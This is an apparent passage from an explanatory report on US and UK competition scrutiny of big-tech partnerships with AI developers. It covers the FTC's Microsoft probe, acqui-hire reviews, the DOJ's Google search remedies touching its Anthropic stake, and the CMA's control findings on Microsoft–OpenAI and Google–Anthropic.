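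Lina Khan approved a civil investigative demand for Microsoft's records in late 2024, after FTC staff had spent more than a year interviewing its competitors and business partners. Such a demand works much like a subpoena and, unlike a 6(b) order, is part of an investigation that can end in a lawsuit. Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025), in *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe*, reported in March 2025 that staff had kept working on the case under Ferguson. Most of the demand's questions concerned software licences, particularly whether Microsoft made its products harder or more expensive to use on rival clouds. About a third concerned AI, and the FTC asked for some records going back to 2016.

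The FTC wanted to know why Microsoft cut spending on its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI. If Microsoft would otherwise have built competing models, the deal may have removed a future rival from the market without anyone buying a company. It is hard to prove what Microsoft would have built. Nylen and colleagues describe its earlier efforts as scattered and disappointing to Nadella, which suggests that the market may have lost little. But Microsoft had the money and data centres to try again, and it later hired Inflection's team to do so. Executives at an unnamed provider in the 6(b) study had made a similar decision, agreeing that paying for generative AI twice made no sense once they had invested in a partner.

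Nylen and colleagues also cited an earlier Bloomberg report that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the OpenAI deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation. Warren and Wyden would ask nearly the same question in April 2025. The FTC was therefore already looking into their main suspicion, and it had legal powers that they lacked.

FTC officials also asked Microsoft's rivals about Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue, according to The Information's *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe*. Microsoft has since given up its exclusive right to sell the models, so a case based on that right would now largely concern past conduct.

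The investigation grew in early 2026. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that at least half a dozen competitors had received demands for information. The questions it described were mainly about licensing and the bundling of AI and security software with products such as Windows and Office. These topics are not closely related to the question of who controls OpenAI.

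In June, Feiner (2026) reported in The Verge article *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* that the FTC had asked competitors about the costs of entering Microsoft's markets and about competing with companies that add AI to an established product. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told her that this kind of information gathering usually comes early in an investigation. He thought AI might be part of an illegal tie, in which a company uses one product to force the sale of another. Microsoft said it was cooperating and that its practices promote competition.

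By then the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans, so no Democratic commissioner could object publicly if they ended the investigation quietly. In that case, outsiders might never learn what the agency concluded about the OpenAI deal.

Two FTC actions in autumn 2026 are easy to confuse with this investigation. In September, Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* on an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that tests AI models. In October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records about AI safety incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. The subpoenas do not indicate that the FTC has begun examining the companies' deals with their investors.

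### Inflection and later hiring deals

In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured its deal with Inflection to avoid merger review. The agency has not announced a case over the deal.

Ferguson returned to the subject in January 2026, when he said that the FTC was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" in case they were attempts to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reports that his fellow commissioner Mark Meador had said the day before that the agency could examine such a deal even if the parties had filed nothing.

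Ferguson said that no single rule determines when hiring a team becomes an acquisition that the parties must report, and that the FTC might need to issue guidance, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) noted that officials also worry that a deal may cripple a young competitor even if nobody has technically bought it.

By June, Ferguson said the agency had become better at learning of these deals early, before they were hard to unwind. He told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the companies believed "they don't have to file with us at all". But guidance on hiring deals would do little about the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships, because both companies kept their staff and the dispute is about investment, contracts and influence.

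### Google's Anthropic stake in the search case

The Justice Department came closer than the FTC to breaking a link between a cloud provider and an AI developer, through an antitrust case about online search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in that market. In November, the department and a group of states asked him to order Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, and to bar it from making new ones.

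Once a court has found an illegal monopoly, it may also restrict conduct that would otherwise be lawful if that helps restore competition, so the proposal did not depend on showing that the stake broke merger law. The plaintiffs feared that Google would use AI to entrench its position in search. Anthropic's models can answer many of the questions people type into a search engine, so Google owned part of a possible rival.

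The plaintiffs dropped the demand on 7 March 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), evidence gathered since November pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", which the document does not specify. Plausibly, Anthropic would have lost a major source of money, and a forced sale of Google's shares would have competed with Anthropic's own fundraising. The law firm Mintz (2025) saw the change as the first concrete sign that the Trump administration would treat AI more lightly than its predecessor had.

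The Justice Department said it was still concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked that Google give notice before investing in, collaborating with or acquiring a competitor or potential competitor in search. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported that Google could keep existing stakes, such as the one in Anthropic. The proposed duty was broader than ordinary premerger notification because it covered collaborations as well as purchases. It would have applied only to Google, so Microsoft could have kept investing in OpenAI under the normal rules.

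Mehta ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he did not require it to sell its Anthropic stake, which the plaintiffs were no longer seeking. Mehta saw generative AI from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as a new source of competition for search, which helped Google keep Chrome. He wrote that "GenAI changed the course of this case", MLex reported.

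The two sides kept arguing about AI while settling the wording of the final judgment. Google (2025) told the court that the plaintiffs' definitions of generative AI products were too broad. Mehta rejected Google's version because he thought the company was improperly seeking more freedom in how it distributed its AI products, and he called part of it a "semantic head fake" (MLex's *Google’s ‘relaxed’ AI remedy proposal rejected by US judge*). The argument was about distributing Google's own AI products, such as Gemini, and not about its ownership of Anthropic shares.

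## What the UK competition authority decided

### The UK merger test

In the UK, companies may choose whether to notify the CMA of a merger, and the CMA can investigate mergers they don't report. Much of the US argument is about whether the companies should have reported their deals, so it does not apply in the UK. UK law also covers weaker forms of control than most merger regimes do. The law firm Weil counted five investigations that the CMA opened from December 2023 onwards into deals between large technology companies and AI developers. The CMA had decided the Microsoft–OpenAI and Google–Anthropic cases before the senators sent their letters.

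Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal's effect on competition only if the deal creates a relevant merger situation. This has three conditions:

- Two businesses cease to be distinct because they come under common ownership or control.
- The target's UK turnover exceeds a set amount (£70 million until the end of 2024), or the two businesses together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK.
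- If the deal has already closed, no more than four months have passed since it closed or since the CMA learned the material facts, whichever came later.

The first condition covers three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means owning a majority of the votes. The second is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy in practice without a majority. The lowest is material influence, which an investor may have if it can veto some of the company's plans, even if it can't decide what they are. "Policy" means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

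A stake of 25 percent or more generally brings material influence, and a smaller one can if it comes with a board seat, according to Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026). Contracts can have the same effect. A supplier of computing power may have material influence over an AI developer without owning any shares if the developer depends on it so heavily that it must adjust its plans to keep the supplier happy.

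A move from one level of control to a higher one can count as a new merger. Without this rule, an investor could gain influence over a small start-up, wait four months and then take control of it with no review.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA twice decided not to investigate Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, first in 2019, when AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreements with OpenAI. CMA staff thought that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this. By then it was too late to review how Microsoft had first acquired that influence, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

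Sam Altman's dismissal and return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 suggested that Microsoft might have gained more control over the company. On 8 December the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and it began collecting the companies' internal documents.

#### What the companies argued

During the investigation, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The admission did Microsoft little harm because the time limit for reviewing that influence had passed. Microsoft denied controlling OpenAI and argued that neither its investments nor its contractual rights let it run the company. It also cited OpenAI's agreement with Apple as evidence that OpenAI acted independently.

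OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it, saying that OpenAI alone chose which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it gave the CMA a different account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs". It later gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The CMA removed the names of the inputs from the published decision.

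By then, OpenAI had a motive for stressing Microsoft's power, since it was planning a restructuring in which the size of Microsoft's stake was still undecided. But the CMA did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone, because internal documents from both companies also showed Microsoft using its position to align OpenAI's plans with its own.

#### The board crisis

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to the partnership, and told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing the decision. The CMA thought that he might not have returned if Microsoft had not offered jobs to him and OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI's executives and staff organised the petition in which a large majority of employees threatened to resign. Microsoft was consulted on the new board only through Altman, and its view was not decisive. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential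 actor, rather than a driver of these events".

This argument is more convincing about how the crisis began than about how it ended. The employees' threat to resign was credible partly because Microsoft had promised them jobs, which few other investors could have done. But the legal test concerns setting a company's commercial policy, which is different from helping to reverse one decision in an emergency.

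#### Money, computing and licences

Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's management, but it had regular contact with senior managers and had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence". Its financial influence then weakened. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a round that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks. The nonprofit's board grew from four members to ten between December 2023 and January 2025, and Altman was the only OpenAI executive on it.

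Supplying computing gave Microsoft a more direct way to pressure OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct as a supplier had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds. The January 2025 agreement, which let OpenAI buy some of its computing elsewhere, reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft but did not end it. The CMA thought Microsoft could still use computing to exert a high degree of influence.

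The licence and related consent terms also affected whom OpenAI worked with. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's API instead. The published text does not include the reason.

OpenAI's agreement with Apple is weaker evidence of independence than Microsoft suggested, because the CMA found that Microsoft seemed content with it. Microsoft had better examples of OpenAI acting independently. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's business customers, and in 2024 it added features for Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive.

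#### Why the CMA found no change of control

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. OpenAI had found new investors, obtained computing from other sources and pursued deals with third parties, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. The CMA therefore concluded that Microsoft had not gained a higher level of control since 2019 and that there was no new merger to review.

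The January 2025 agreement weighed heavily in the CMA's decision. In summarising its reasons, the CMA singled out OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing, and it limited its conclusion to the partnership "in its current form". Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025) likewise stresses how heavily the decision relied on changes made after the investigation opened. The CMA did not say whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI at some point in 2023 or 2024. That would have been harder to decide, because OpenAI then had no other cloud provider and depended more on Microsoft's money.

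The investigation may have encouraged the companies to loosen their ties. But OpenAI's growing demand for computing power is enough on its own to explain the change, and the CMA linked the new terms to that demand.

### Google and Anthropic

In Google's case, the CMA considered whether Google had material influence, the lowest level of control, over Anthropic. On 19 November 2024 it decided that Google did not. It gave its reasons in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

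Google had no voting rights in Anthropic and no seat on its board, and its convertible loans could turn only into more non-voting shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects some of its directors. Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, none of the trustees had ever worked at Google.

Google had a right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues under a side letter, a supplementary agreement first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the letter only in April 2024, through its investigation of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. A weakness of voluntary notification is that the authority may not know about the private terms that would make a deal worth investigating.

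The CMA accepted that consultation rights could contribute to material influence, but thought this unlikely here because other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because Amazon and Google, although they compete for Anthropic's cloud spending, both sell their own AI models and could share an interest in how hard Anthropic competes with them. The CMA had firmer evidence from the companies' internal documents, in which it found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

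Cloud supply and distribution did not change the CMA's decision, because Anthropic appeared to have arranged both to avoid depending on a single company. The CMA noted that a supplier can have material influence without being the only supplier. It found that Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, but most of it was technical and about carrying out their agreements. None of those agreements required Anthropic to get Google's consent for a course of action.

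| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Call for comments | 8 December 2023 | 30 July 2024 |
| Decision | 5 March 2025 | 19 November 2024 |
| Question about control | Had material influence become de facto control? | Was there material influence? |
| Votes | Limited to investor protections | None |
| Right to appoint a director | None after 2023 | None |
| Cloud supply | Exclusive until January 2025, partly exclusive afterwards | Non-exclusive |
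| Finding on control | High degree of material influence, no de facto control | No material influence |
| Size conditions | Left undecided | Turnover too low, share of supply left undecided |
| Effect on competition | Left undecided | Left undecided |

In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that the partnership was too small to qualify for merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the authority had no basis for finding that the two companies had a combined 25 percent share of any product or service. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

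### Why these decisions were not clearances

The CMA decided only that it lacked the power to review the partnerships under merger law. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer at Fladgate, described the grounds of the Microsoft decision as "purely procedural" in Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe*. But news reports often described the outcomes as approvals, as in the headlines *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (Bloomberg, 2025) and *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* (TechRepublic).

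By contrast, the CMA found a relevant merger situation in Microsoft's deal with Inflection, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It then examined the deal's effect on competition and cleared it in September 2024.

The CMA did not decide whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harmed competition, although it had set out several concerns. Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which could harm competition in cloud services and office software. OpenAI was also a potentially important customer for other suppliers of AI computing, and Microsoft and OpenAI competed in models and chatbots. The CMA wrote that its finding did not mean "that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership. Joel Bamford, its executive director for mergers, said that nobody should read the decision as "a clean bill of health".

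The CMA can still act under the rules on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position, which do not require a merger. It can also study a whole market, as it did in its inquiry into cloud services. In January 2025 that inquiry provisionally found that partnerships with AI developers may be important in the competition to supply AI computing.

### Criticism of the CMA

Critics objected to how long the Microsoft case took and when it ended. Weil, a law firm that has represented Microsoft, complained that the CMA had put the companies through a 15-month investigation "only to determine it had no jurisdiction". The formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Nearly all the work took place before then, when the statutory deadline for a first-stage decision did not yet apply. The CMA's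 *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) shows that the Google case took less than four months from the call for comments.

Bamford acknowledged the delay in a LinkedIn post quoted in Thurrott's *UK CMA Clears Microsoft Partnership with OpenAI*, blaming the complexity of the partnership, its changing terms and a "mutual desire for open dialogue" with the companies. *Open and shut*, a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, adds that the CMA examined large volumes of internal documents. That review explains much of the delay, since contract terms alone could not show who determined OpenAI's policy. The delay also let the companies change the facts before the CMA ruled on them.

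The campaign group Foxglove suspected political pressure. In January 2025 the government had removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his response to its request for ideas to promote growth. It replaced him temporarily with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, and in February it told the CMA to favour "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions". Rosa Curling, Foxglove's co-executive director, told the BBC that the CMA had held the decision for over a year and then found nothing wrong within weeks of Gurr's arrival (BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*).

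The CMA answered the BBC by pointing to Bamford's post, which explained the delay but not the timing. Its earlier decisions are a better defence. It had found, while Bokkerink was still chair, that the Amazon and Google partnerships did not qualify for review, and it had declined to investigate Microsoft's new agreements in early 2023. The CMA was under political pressure, but there is no public evidence that this changed its decision. Outsiders cannot rule that out either, because the line between material influence and de facto control is a matter of judgement and the CMA withheld much of the evidence it used to draw that line.

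### Reforms and later investments

The UK changed its size conditions on 1 January 2025, when merger provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect. The turnover threshold rose from £70 million to £100 million. The Act also exempted some small mergers. Mills & Reeve's *The UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumer Bill* described these as mergers involving only businesses with UK turnover below £10 million.

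More important for AI deals, the Act added another way to meet the size condition, which one company can satisfy by itself. It needs a 33 percent share of supply and £350 million of UK turnover, according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, writing when the bill was before Parliament. The other company needs only a link to the UK. A large cloud provider's deal with a small AI developer could therefore qualify even if their products do not overlap. Amazon's partnership might have met this condition, but the change would not have altered the outcome for Google or Microsoft, whose cases failed on the question of control.

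The government proposed narrowing the control test in January 2026. The Department for Business and Trade's consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, sought to make it clearer which mergers the CMA would investigate. According to Willkie, the plan would replace the open-ended assessment of material influence with a closed list of criteria. If the list left out supply contracts and licences, the CMA could no longer rely on the commercial ties that gave Microsoft much of its influence over OpenAI.

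The CMA welcomed the proposals as "specific refinements" and warned against more sweeping changes. *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, raised concerns about the CMA's independence because the plans also covered how it makes decisions and came a year after the government removed its chair.

In May 2026 the government announced a Competition Reform Bill. In *King's Speech*, HSF Kramer expects the bill to make it clearer to companies whether the CMA is likely to review a merger. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* reports that the government had not yet published its response to the consultation. The CMA had revised its guidance in October 2025, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law, but guidance does not change the statutory test.

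Microsoft's later stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI would not automatically count as a new merger in the UK. A holding of that size usually brings material influence, which Microsoft already had, so the CMA would need evidence that Microsoft had gained de facto control. As of June 2026, the CMA had listed no further steps in the Microsoft case since publishing its full decision in April 2025.

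Google's later investments could matter more, because any move from no influence to material influence would be a new merger. Anthropic's larger purchases of Google's chips and Google's plan to invest up to $40 billion are both relevant to whether Google has gained material influence, although Anthropic also has Amazon and Microsoft as suppliers. The CMA had listed no further step in the Google case as of January 2026, three months before Google announced the plan. It would probably list any review of the new investment as a separate case.
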